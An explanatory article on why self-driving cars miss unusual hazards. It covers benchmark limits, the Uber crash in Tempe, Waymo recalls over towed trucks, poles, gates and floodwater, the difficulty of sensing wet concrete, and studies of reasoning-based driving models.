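Detection has improved quickly, but no method scores best on every benchmark. PixOOD has the weakest street-scene results of the newer methods, yet its average precision on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes was 93.6, compared with 77.8 for LARAD. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's lower score to its reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated objects. A single benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to which objects a system can detect at which distance.

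Pixel scores can also hide missed objects, because a lorry covers far more pixels than a brick. Chan and colleagues therefore also counted whole objects. They counted an object as found if the flagged area overlapped it by more than a set fraction, and a flagged patch as false if too little of it lay on a real object. With that fraction at 25%, maximised entropy missed 136 of the 388 road obstacles and reported 151 false ones. Its pixel score, an FPR95 of 0.8%, had looked close to perfect, although the object count used a different threshold for flagging pixels.

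The newest figures need similar care because FPR95 doesn't measure whether the wrongly flagged pixels are clustered. In an image with a million road pixels, an FPR95 of 0.05% means 500 wrongly flagged pixels. These could be harmless scattered specks or several false objects, since the smallest obstacles in the test cover roughly 50 pixels.

These tests also become less useful when developers train models on their data, because the objects in them are then no longer unknown to those models. ByteDance's team, for example, included Lost and Found in the data for training and testing UniUGP.

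### Why rare false alarms still mean constant braking

A car that processes 10 frames a second processes 36,000 an hour. If it raised a false alarm in only 0.1% of them, it would raise 36 an hour, or nearly two per mile at an average of 20 mph. If a real unknown object blocked its path once every 100 hours, the car would raise 3,600 false alarms for each real object. To brake needlessly only once in 1,000 hours, it could raise no more than one false alarm in 36 million frames.

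Waiting for several alarms in a row can still leave many false alarms, because successive frames tend to repeat the same mistake, as with the litter bin in the cone example. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in three years of non-stop driving. If each one has an even chance of recurring in the next frame, the car gets nine runs of three every hour. Waiting for the third frame also adds 4 metres to the stopping distance at 45 mph.

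A developer can't simply make a car stop for everything it fails to recognise, because needless braking can injure people. NHTSA investigated Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after sudden, unexpected braking led to rear-end collisions. It counted four crashes, three of them with injuries, and closed the investigation after Zoox issued a recall covering 258 vehicles. The crashes illustrate the danger of sudden braking, whatever caused it.

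### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms too, and their solution contributed to the outcome in Tempe. The car, a modified Volvo with a human operator at the wheel, was travelling at about 45 mph at night. A woman was walking across the road from the left, pushing a bicycle, at a place with no crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed what the software recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
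|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

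Whenever the software changed its label for the woman, it stopped using her earlier positions. It then had no movement to measure, so it usually treated her as stationary. If it labelled an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, it assumed the object would continue along that lane. It always treated objects labelled "other" as stationary. A tracker that ignored the labels could have used the same lidar readings to work out that something was moving steadily towards the car's lane.

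At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass to the right of the object, a pedestrian who was walking in that direction. By 1.2 seconds, that path was no longer possible and the software registered an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over. But the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

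Uber's system was also designed not to brake hard if doing so could only make a crash less severe. Uber had turned off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that braking system on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

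Uber's software had classes for both people and bicycles, but it failed on an unusual combination of the two, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had made an HD map of the route, but the map didn't help. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake hard even when braking can't prevent a collision.

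Software also has to allow for people who briefly disappear from view. In November 2026 Waymo issued a recall after one of its cars followed a police officer's directions at a junction and then had a collision when something hid the officer for a moment, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Waymo's recalls over a towed truck, poles and gates

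On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, sticking out into the next lane. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, states that the software may have wrongly predicted how a vehicle towed this way would move. Waymo (2024) blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks.

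A detector for unknown objects might have found nothing to flag, because pickups and tow trucks are both ordinary. The towed pickup was unusual in that it kept travelling in a direction it wasn't facing. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo began installing a software update nine days after the collisions.

In May 2024 an empty Waymo pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists the conditions that could lead to such a collision. The pole had to stand within the road and in the car's intended path, with no hard edge around it on the map and nothing nearby that the car would avoid anyway. The perception system also had to give the pole a "low damage score". Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety engineer, argues in *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) that the software correctly recognised the pole but had wrongly recorded it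 as safe to hit. Koopman admits that this explanation is partly speculation, but it fits the report's reference to a "low damage score".

Waymo updated both the software and the map on 672 vehicles. The new map marked a hard road edge between poles and the drivable surface, so a car could avoid a mapped pole even if its perception system still misjudged it. Only the software change could help a car avoid a pole that appeared after the mapping survey.

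Waymo's recall over gates and chains concerns thin objects, which are hard to capture with lidar or occupancy grids. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 into incidents including collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. It cited seven collisions with gates or chains since December 2022, and Waymo later told it about nine more, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). None caused injuries. The report attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to the car's response, so it is unclear how many barriers the cars failed to detect.

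In November 2024, 23 months after the first of these collisions, Waymo released the software that it counts as the remedy. The towed-truck update had taken nine days. Waymo was already working on barriers when the investigation began, which suggests they were a harder problem than one oddly towed truck, though the company may also have given them less priority. The new software reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024. The recall, issued in May 2025, covered 1,212 vehicles, and Waymo said that the software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025 without further action, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

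## Judging whether a surface can be driven on: wet concrete and floodwater

Lidar can detect gates, poles and mattresses because they stand up from the road. Wet concrete is harder to detect because crews level it flush with the street, so lidar measures a flat surface where the map shows road. An occupancy grid correctly marks the space above the slab as empty. The slab is also about as grey as tarmac, so its anomaly score will probably be low, like the mattress's.

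The slab must be strong enough to bear a car's weight, but none of these sensors measures its strength. Concrete hardens through a chemical reaction between cement and water. Its surface can lose its wet shine and look finished long before the slab is strong enough for traffic.

Floodwater is also flat, and its depth isn't visible from the surface. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) lists stalled vehicles, washed-out pavement and fast currents among the dangers beneath shallow-looking water.

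Researchers have recorded wet and flooded roads with car sensors, but nobody seems to have published a study of unset concrete. Any account of how it would appear in a self-driving car's sensor data is therefore an inference from basic physics and the research on water.

### What each sensor returns

| Sensor | Wet concrete | Standing water | Ice | Pothole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Grey surface, shiny at first | Reflections of sky and buildings | The road beneath, if the ice is clear | Dark patch, much like a shadow or a repair |
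| Polarised camera | Polarised glare while the surface is wet | Polarised glare, strongest near the car | Polarised glare if the ice is smooth | Little contrast unless water fills it |
| Infrared camera | Much like any other wet surface | Dark at wavelengths that water absorbs | Dark at slightly different wavelengths | Little contrast if dry |
| Lidar | Weak echo while wet, then ordinary flat ground | Few or no points | Few points if the ice is smooth | A dip at close range, mostly hidden further away |
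| Radar | Very weak echo | Very weak echo | Very weak echo | Weak echo, mainly from the far edge |

The best measurements behind this table are of lidar on wet and flooded roads. The whole concrete column and the radar row are inference.

*SmartRSD* (2024) notes that a dry road may look wet to a colour camera in low light or when it reflects a lamp, and concludes that images alone may not be enough to tell wet roads from dry ones. A camera could also mistake fresh concrete for a dry surface once the concrete has lost its shine.

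A polarised camera measures whether light waves vibrate more in one direction than in others, as they do after reflecting off water. The method works best on water that the car has almost reached, because the effect is strongest where the line of sight meets the water at about 37 degrees. For a camera mounted 2 metres up, that point is less than 3 metres ahead. At 45 metres, the reflected light is only about 8% polarised.

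Infrared cameras can help tell water from ice. *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025) describes networks that use colour or infrared images to sort roads into wet, dry, snowy and icy. Fresh concrete contains a lot of water, so it might stand out on a dry day but not after rain. Thermal cameras could pick up the heat that concrete gives off as it sets, though sunshine and shade also change a road's temperature.

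In *FRED*, Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) report that lidar often doesn't return reliable points over most of a stretch of water. Their recordings come from five places around Brisbane, and most were made after a major flood in early 2025. They drove a Renault Zoe with cameras and lidar as close to the water as was safe.

The reason is that smooth water acts as a mirror and sends most of a shallow pulse onwards, away from the car. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) gives a formula for the part that does come back from a road under a thin layer of water:

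T = T_air × ρ × T_water / (1 − ρ × R_water)

Here T_air is the share of the pulse that enters the water, ρ is the share that the road beneath reflects, and T_water is the share that gets back out. R_water is the share that bounces down again from the underside of the water's surface. Suppose that the road reflects 20% of the light and lies 45 metres ahead of a lidar mounted 2 metres up. About 24% of the pulse then enters the water, and 24% of the light coming back gets out:

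T = 0.24 × 0.2 × 0.24 / (1 − 0.2 × 0.76) = 1.4%

A dry road would return 20%, so the wet road's echo is about 7% as strong. *Robo3D* (2023), a test of how well perception works with poor sensor data, simulates this effect by deleting each ground point whose weakened echo falls below the sensor's background noise.

A patch with no lidar points is a useful but ambiguous warning, because a dip behind a rise or very dark tarmac can leave the same gap. An occupancy grid leaves such cells at a 50% probability of being occupied, and the developer has to decide whether the planner may drive into them.

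Water can also produce lidar points in the wrong place. In road tests described in *All Weather Perception* (2016), pulses bounced off the wet road on their way to or from other objects. The lidar calculates position as if each pulse had travelled in a straight line, so these points appeared below the street. The software then estimated the ground to be lower than it was, which could make a shallow puddle look like a hole.

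A real pothole is difficult to measure from a distance because lidar pulses reach the road at a shallow angle. At 45 metres, a pulse that just clears the near edge of a hole half a metre long drops only about 2 centimetres before it reaches the far side, so the lidar can't measure the bottom of a hole 10 centimetres deep until the car is much closer.

Radar works well in rain, but it isn't necessarily good at judging road surfaces. Its waves are a few millimetres long, so most surfaces are smooth enough to reflect them forwards, away from the car, as water does with light. *Fuzzy-Logic and Deep Learning for Environmental Condition-Aware Road Surface Classification* (2025) lists polarimetric radar, which compares echoes in different polarisations, among the sensors that researchers have used to classify surfaces. Polarimetric radar could help detect wetness, but it wouldn't directly show whether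 concrete had set.

### How early the car has to know

The distance a car needs to stop, once it starts braking, is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 40 mph, which is 17.9 metres per second, and a firm but not violent 3.5 m/s², that gives:

d = 17.9² / (2 × 3.5) = 46 metres

A beam from a lidar 2 metres above the ground hits the road at that distance at an angle of about 2.5 degrees. The table shows how quickly the view gets worse as speed rises. It assumes a camera at the same height with the same resolution as the one in Brisbane, whose images have 1,200 rows of pixels and cover 31.9 degrees from top to bottom.

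| Speed | Braking distance | Viewing angle | Image rows filled by a patch 5 m long | Lidar echo from road under water, compared with dry road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 11 m | 9.9° | 112 | 46% |
| 25 mph | 18 m | 6.4° | 52 | 27% |
| 40 mph | 46 m | 2.5° | 9 | 7% |
| 55 mph | 86 m | 1.3° | 3 | 2% |

At 40 mph, the car has to judge the surface from a strip of image nine pixels high and a lidar echo that may be too weak to detect. Half a second of processing adds 9 metres to the stopping distance, so the car has to decide about 55 metres before it reaches the surface.

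The lidar that Malone and colleagues used has beams 0.7 degrees apart. If one beam meets the road 46 metres ahead, the next one down meets it at 36 metres, so a whole 5-metre slab could lie between them. The manufacturer specifies a range of 45 metres for dark targets that reflect 10% of the light. A robotaxi's lidar is likely to be much better. With beams 0.1 degrees apart, the gap would shrink to less than 2 metres, but the angle at which a beam meets the road would stay the same because it depends only on the lidar's height and the distance.

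Braking twice as hard would halve the braking distance if the road had enough grip. Wet roads have less grip, and sudden braking also risks a collision from behind. It is safer for the car to slow down before it has identified the surface, as a driver does when approaching a dark patch in the rain. At 20 mph, the car can wait until the patch is about 11 metres away before deciding whether to stop.

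### Learning which ground is drivable

The need to judge ground beyond the range of lidar is an old problem. Stanley, a car built at Stanford University, won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a driverless race of 132 miles through the Mojave Desert. Its lasers could map obstacles reliably only about 22 metres ahead, which limited its safe speed to about 25 mph. A camera extended its range:

1. The lasers found a flat, drivable patch just ahead of the car.
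2. The software located that patch in the camera image and recorded its colours.
3. It searched the rest of the image for ground of similar colours.
4. If the drivable colours continued far enough ahead, the car could speed up. Otherwise it slowed to a speed at which the lasers alone were enough.

This is self-supervised learning, because the lasers supplied the labels and nobody had to mark the road by hand. The software kept updating the colours it used to recognise the road, so Stanley could adapt as the soil and light changed.

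A simplified version with brightness alone shows how the comparison works. The software measures how far a pixel x lies from the average μ of the nearby road, in units of the road's usual variation σ:

D = |x − μ| / σ

If the road averages 120 with a variation of 10, a dark bush at 60 has a D of 6, and the software rejects it. A slab of wet concrete at 130 has a D of 1, so the software would accept it as part of the road. Stanley's method assumes that ground is drivable if it looks like drivable ground, which isn't true of wet concrete.

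Later robots have learned about surfaces by recording how much each one shook them or made their wheels slip. These recordings measure the ground itself, not only its appearance. But such a robot mostly collects examples of ground it managed to cross, and it can learn that wet concrete is soft only by driving into it and getting stuck.

For ordinary streets, researchers have mostly trained networks to classify the surface. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) reports a system that distinguished wet roads from dry ones with 86% accuracy. Other researchers use the sound of the tyres, which changes on a wet road, but this works only once the car is already on the surface. Even a perfect wet-or-dry classifier could not determine whether a street is passable, because every street is wet in heavy rain and nearly all of them can still be driven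 on.

*Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* finds that systems for detecting wet pavement often need new labels or more training when used in a new region. *Knowledge-Guided Floodwater Level Reasoning for Cloud-Edge Collaborative Monitoring* (2026) similarly argues that flood detectors tend to memorise how the water looked in their training images and then do worse on complicated real roads.

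Little public data exists to correct this. Puddle-1000, for years one of the main collections for detecting water on roads, had 985 images and no lidar data. Malone and colleagues report that it became unavailable when its hosting service shut down. Their own collection has about 5,340 samples, but from only five locations.

Some newer methods estimate depth from things standing in the water. One finds people and vehicles in the image and estimates the depth around each, and another compares the waterline with a person's joints. If the water reaches the middle of a wheel 65 centimetres across, it is about 32 centimetres deep there. These methods cannot estimate depth on an empty street, and the water may be deeper a few metres further on.

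*LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) tests a vision-language model on the same task. Simple instructions worked better for shallow floods, while asking the model to reason in steps improved its estimates of deeper ones. The model handles only still images and needs more powerful hardware than cars typically carry. The study's description of current driving systems as "largely blind to standing water" is too strong for Waymo, whose car detected the flood in San Antonio in April 2026. However, a car can detect water without knowing its depth.

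A map can supply the missing depth, as in Templeton's puddle example. Malone and colleagues recorded the same roads again months later, when they were dry, so that others could develop methods that use such a map. If still water meets the road at a mapped height of 10.4 metres and the road's lowest point is at 9.9 metres, the water there is 50 centimetres deep. The calculation fails if the flood has washed the road away, and it does not measure the current.

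### Clues around the surface

Wet concrete is usually easier to identify from its surroundings than from its surface. A new slab tends to have formwork beside it, the boards that hold concrete in place until it sets. There may also be cones, workers with trowels or a mixer lorry. These all stand above the ground, so a car can detect them from further away than it can judge a flat surface.

Bayes' rule shows how much these clues can add. Suppose the odds that a lane contains unset concrete are 1 to 100,000, and that a smooth, grey patch is three times as likely to appear in a lane with unset concrete as in one without it. Seeing the patch raises the odds only to 3 in 100,000. If cones, workers and a mixer lorry together are 10,000 times as likely to appear near unset concrete as elsewhere, seeing them too raises the odds to 30,000 to 100,000, a chance of about 23%. A chance that high is more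 than enough reason for the car to stay out, even though it still can't tell whether the slab is soft.

The Cruise car in San Francisco could have used the cones and flag workers as warnings, so it didn't need to judge the concrete itself. A driving system that responded correctly to such warnings would avoid most wet concrete without a special sensor.

But context doesn't help when the clues are missing or the software misreads them. A crew may leave just one cone beside a slab that needs another day to harden, or someone may move the cone. Waymo's cars have also repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes despite the cones. The Straits Times reported that on 19 November 2026, five months after its first recall for freeway construction zones, Waymo filed another over closed freeway lanes and was still working on the remedy.

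Floods have their own clues, such as a kerb that disappears under the water or a stalled car with water up to its doors. Other traffic can be misleading. A pickup may get through water that would stop a Jaguar, and the water may have been shallower when another driver went through ten minutes earlier.

### Waymo's flood recall

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car in San Antonio detected a flood but still drove into it at reduced speed. The water washed the empty car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month.

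According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, recall 26E026, on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The report gives no cause for this defect. The car may have lacked a good estimate of the water's depth, or it may have given a good estimate too little weight. Slowing down is sensible while the car gathers more information, but it has to stop if it reaches the water without determining whether it can get through.

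Waymo applied the interim remedy, the weather limits and map changes, on the day of the accident. Its Safety Board decided on the recall four days later. The interim measures reduce the chance that a car will have to judge whether it can drive through water, but they don't improve its ability to do so.

An incident in Atlanta a month later showed the weakness of that approach. Quartz (2026) reported that on 20 May an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road and stopped there for about an hour. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* says the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert. More than 2 inches of rain fell that afternoon. Waymo uses such alerts, among other signals, to plan its service, but when an alert comes after the flooding, the car has only its own sensors and software to rely on.

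Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that a handful of other cars were "temporarily waylaid" in the same storm, but that only one car needed recovery (*Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause*, 2026). AccuWeather reported that Rachael Knudsen, a journalist at the newspaper, was riding in a Waymo that drove through flooded roads several times before leaving her stranded.

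By 21 May Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio had been without rides since late April. AccuWeather also lists Nashville among the cities where service was suspended. Service returned to Atlanta after a week, but not to San Antonio until September. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told TTNews that pausing was right in the short term but that a robotaxi service must eventually work in bad weather.

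NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, required Waymo to describe a final remedy in an amended report, but no such report seems to be public. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that by the time service resumed there, Waymo had changed how its system reacts to weather alerts and updated the software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) also reports that the pause was partly for work on detecting floodwater. These changes may be the final remedy, but the public record doesn't confirm it.

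The next big storm, on 18 November, produced a different failure. Downtown San Francisco had 2.31 inches of rain, and the mayor, Daniel Lurie, said at least five Waymos had stopped on flooded streets (Infobae, *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados*, 2026). *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes one that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few lanes still open to other traffic.

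It is unclear whether the software stopped these cars because it judged the water too deep or whether the water disabled them. The software seems to have stopped the car on Oak Street, while CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes another, on Bayshore Boulevard, as disabled. If the new software made the cars more cautious, one would expect them to err by stopping too often, but Waymo hasn't said that it did.

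Poor depth estimates can make a car enter dangerous water or stop at harmless puddles. Suppose that 25 centimetres of water is enough to endanger a car, and that its depth estimates are typically off by 10 centimetres in either direction. To enter water that deep no more than one time in 40, the car must refuse any water it estimates to be deeper than about 5 centimetres, so it would stop at many harmless puddles. If the typical error fell to 3 centimetres, the car could accept estimates of up to 19 centimetres at the same risk.

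Waymo paused its Bay Area service for the following week's storms rather than rely on the cars' judgement. The pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the expected flooding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

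## Choosing an action when the situation is new

A company can train its cars to recognise wet concrete and floodwater, but the next hazard may be one that nobody there has thought of. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this argument in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* in August 2023, soon after a Cruise car sank into wet concrete. He called the incident "a novel edge case", meaning an event unusual enough to confuse a trained system. He wrote that more data would not solve the problem, because there is always something new.

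Marcus had held this view for years. In a 2016 interview that he quotes at length, he said that people can use common sense in unfamiliar situations, whereas driving systems "are just memorizing things". In his example, a driver who comes across a parade can see that the street is full of people and wait, even without knowing much about parades, but software built to detect individuals may be unable to interpret the crowd.

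In *Of moose and artificial intelligence*, an editorial for the engineering society SAE, Visnic (2023) asked whether somebody had to train the Cruise car specifically to recognise wet cement. If so, Visnic did not want to rely on that day's software including that training.

Self-driving cars will always meet unusual events, but this does not mean that a trained system will fail when it meets one. Researchers can test whether it does.

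### Familiar routes with one thing changed

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) presents such a test in CARLA, a driving simulator that many researchers use for closed-loop tests. The test has 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair is a standard CARLA situation, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. The other keeps the same place and traffic but makes one change, such as replacing the pedestrian with a crocodile. If a model passes the standard route and fails the changed one, the change is the likely reason. There are 17 kinds of changed scenario, and developers may not train on any of them.

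| System | Success on standard routes | Success on changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The first seven systems learned to drive from data, and their success rates fell by an average of 22.8% relative to their original scores. SimLingo, for example, lost 24.3 percentage points, or 30.6% of its original score.

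To find out which changes did the damage, Gerstenecker and colleagues looked at the four strongest learned models: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. They combined the success rate S with a driving score D, which also gives credit for partly successful drives:

H = 2 × D × S / (D + S)

H is high only if both D and S are high. H fell by 7.2% when the car had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, and by 33.6% when it had to steer round an unfamiliar obstacle. H fell by 53.6% when the car needed behaviour that is rare in the training data, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. The models did best when the unfamiliar object was out of the car's path and they only had to keep driving.

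The models did worst when a wall blocked the road. All four fell from a combined score of around 100 to zero. On four of the five wall routes, the wall carried a full-size picture of a road, which some models treated as a continuation of the real one. The picture can't fully explain the failures, because a score of zero means the models also failed on the route without it, and TransFuser++ has lidar, which measures a flat surface whatever is printed on it.

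In other scenarios, a model detected the obstacle and still drove at it. At one blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its way but planned to continue at full speed. SimLingo, which both drives and describes the scene in words, collided on 87% of the routes where a group of pedestrians walked along its lane. Its descriptions often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

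PlanT 2.0 is the clearest evidence that perception was not the only cause. The simulator gives this planner the true positions of the objects around it, so it has no camera images to misread. Its combined score still fell by 69.5% at fully blocked roads, the largest drop of any model. It scored 100 at standard roadworks, but zero when the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign. It also swerved around a harmless mailbox on the centre line, roughly where a cone would stand in CARLA's roadworks. PlanT seems to have learned to change lanes when cones appear in certain places, rather than to keep out of occupied space.

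The rule-based expert's score hardly fell, but the expert also has the advantage of receiving the true positions, and Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. Its score therefore shows that a car can complete the routes safely, but not that hand-written rules can handle situations their writers didn't foresee.

The results support Marcus's claim that driving systems memorise, at least for research models in the CARLA simulator. CARLA is only partly realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the scores carry over to real roads. A fleet trained on millions of real miles may have learned something more general.

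### Adding a model that can reason

Marcus wanted systems that rely less on what happens to be in their training data and more on reasoning. Developers have since tried to add that reasoning with vision-language models. These models are trained on text and images from well beyond driving, so they may connect wet concrete with sinking even if no car in the fleet has ever encountered it. The difficulty is turning that knowledge into steering and braking fast enough.

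Waymo pairs a fast network with a slower vision-language model, a design it calls "Think Fast and Think Slow". The slower model draws on the general knowledge of Google's Gemini and is meant to add warnings like the one about the burning vehicle. Both models send their output to the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.

The full models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them, a process called distillation. If the examples used for this training include few unusual events, the smaller models may not learn the knowledge that the vision-language model was meant to supply. Waymo says the smaller models keep the superior performance of the large ones, but its account includes no separate figures for rare events.

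The chipmaker Nvidia has published much more detail about its own system, including test results. *Alpamayo-R1*, its 2025 paper, describes a model that works like this:

1. A vision-language model receives camera images and the car's recent motion.
2. It writes a short explanation that links a decision to its cause, such as moving right because barriers block part of the lane.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random values for acceleration and steering.
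4. It adjusts those values in ten steps until they describe a drivable path for the next 6.4 seconds.

Each step in the last stage follows the formula

a_new = a + 0.1 × v(a, o, r)

Here a is the current set of accelerations and curves, o is what the car has observed and r is the written explanation. The network has learned v, the direction in which to move the values. Suppose that one acceleration starts at a random +3 m/s² and the right value is −2. A perfectly trained network would give a v of −5, so ten steps of −0.5 each would bring the value to −2. This method is much faster than writing out a path number by number. Nvidia reports a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests.

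The decisions in Nvidia's training examples come from a fixed list of 15, including yielding, changing lanes and pulling over. The causes of those decisions are not limited to a list, so a person or another model can label a scene with a new cause as long as the decision is one of the 15.

According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), training with written explanations cut the average error of the planned path by 12% on difficult recordings, compared with training on paths alone. The car left the road in 11% of 75 hard simulated scenarios, down from 17%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

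Nvidia also found that better explanations don't automatically lead to better driving. Before the final stage of training, the explanation matched the planned path in 62% of cases. When the researchers rewarded only the quality of the explanation, the share fell to 53%. It rose to 85% when they also rewarded matching.

The planned path can differ from the written explanation partly because the action expert can plan without using the explanation. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the action expert reads the vision-language model's internal state at every layer. That state covers the images and the car's past motion as well as the written words.

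Later models in the family are larger. NVIDIA says Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, only 2 billion of them in the action expert. Techedt's *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving* reports that NVIDIA mainly intends these models as teachers, which developers can distil into smaller ones for their cars.

### Whether the car follows the reasoning

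*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on unusual scenes from real roads. The scenes came from the test portion of KITScenes LongTail, a collection of 1,000 scenes recorded over two years that includes accidents, closed roads, night driving and bad weather. Each planned path scores from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like the human expert. A safe path that ignores the navigation instruction scores at most 4.

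The table shows results for four driving models that reason in words. Three models that don't reason in words scored between 2.7 and 3.5. "Stated actions" are the steering and speed changes that a model describes in its reasoning. Wagner and colleagues also used simple vehicle physics to carry out these actions in place of the model's own path.

| Model | Score | Score with reasoning removed | Scenes where all stated actions match the path | Score when the car follows the stated actions |
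|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 | 29% | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 | 39% | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 | 16% | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 | 14% | 4.69 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better. That is true of OneVL and the two Alpamayo models, but AutoVLA scored lower than two of the models without reasoning. The written reasoning doesn't seem to explain the advantage, because removing it barely changed the scores and slightly improved three of the four. Larger networks or more driving data may explain the better models' lead.

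In tests of ten models, including general-purpose ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each model's stated actions differed from its planned ones in 50% to 97% of scenes. In one example, a model's stated actions were to slow down and steer left because part of its lane was closed, but its planned actions were to drive straight on at the same speed. The measure is strict because a mismatch in one of four actions counts as a disagreement. For Alpamayo 2, 56% of individual stated actions matched the planned ones.

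For eight of the ten models, the stated actions were better than the planned path. A developer could improve these models just by making the car do what the text describes. The exceptions were the Alpamayo models, whose planned paths were better than their stated actions. This may be partly because a short description is less precise than a path. The human expert's driving scored only 5.93 after the researchers reduced it to the same kind of simple actions.

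All these scores come from single planned paths. They correlate only moderately (0.59) with results from closed-loop simulation, in which the car drives on and can correct itself, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one model drives better than another.

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the mismatch in Alpamayo 1.5. When they placed a stationary obstacle in the car's lane in simulation, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. The model had detected the obstacle, since a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal state whether one was there.

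The planned speed depended mainly on how fast the car had been going. On recordings that Nvidia had flagged as unusual, removing the record of the car's past motion changed the planned distance about 12 times as much as blanking out the cameras. In another test, the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane. The share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the distance the car planned to travel changed by only 41 centimetres.

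A driving system can easily learn from its training data to base its next speed on its recent speed, because recent speed is usually a good guide over a few seconds. Human drivers rarely approach a stationary obstacle so fast that they have to brake hard, so recordings of their driving contain few examples in which this habit fails.

Cercola and colleagues then showed that the model was able to brake. Without changing its weights, they added a correction to each step of the action expert that pulled the path back if it went past a safe stopping point. When the correction used the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. The remaining collisions were all with obstacles at 8 metres, some of which left too little room to stop. In closed-loop scenes that required braking, the car hit a stopped vehicle in 13 of 24 runs without the correction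 and in none with it.

A real car doesn't receive an obstacle's exact position. When the researchers estimated the position from the model's internal state, the correction still worked well at new places in the same simulator, but the method failed in a second simulator with different graphics. It also had trouble telling a stopped vehicle from one moving ahead in traffic, which would cause a lot of needless braking.

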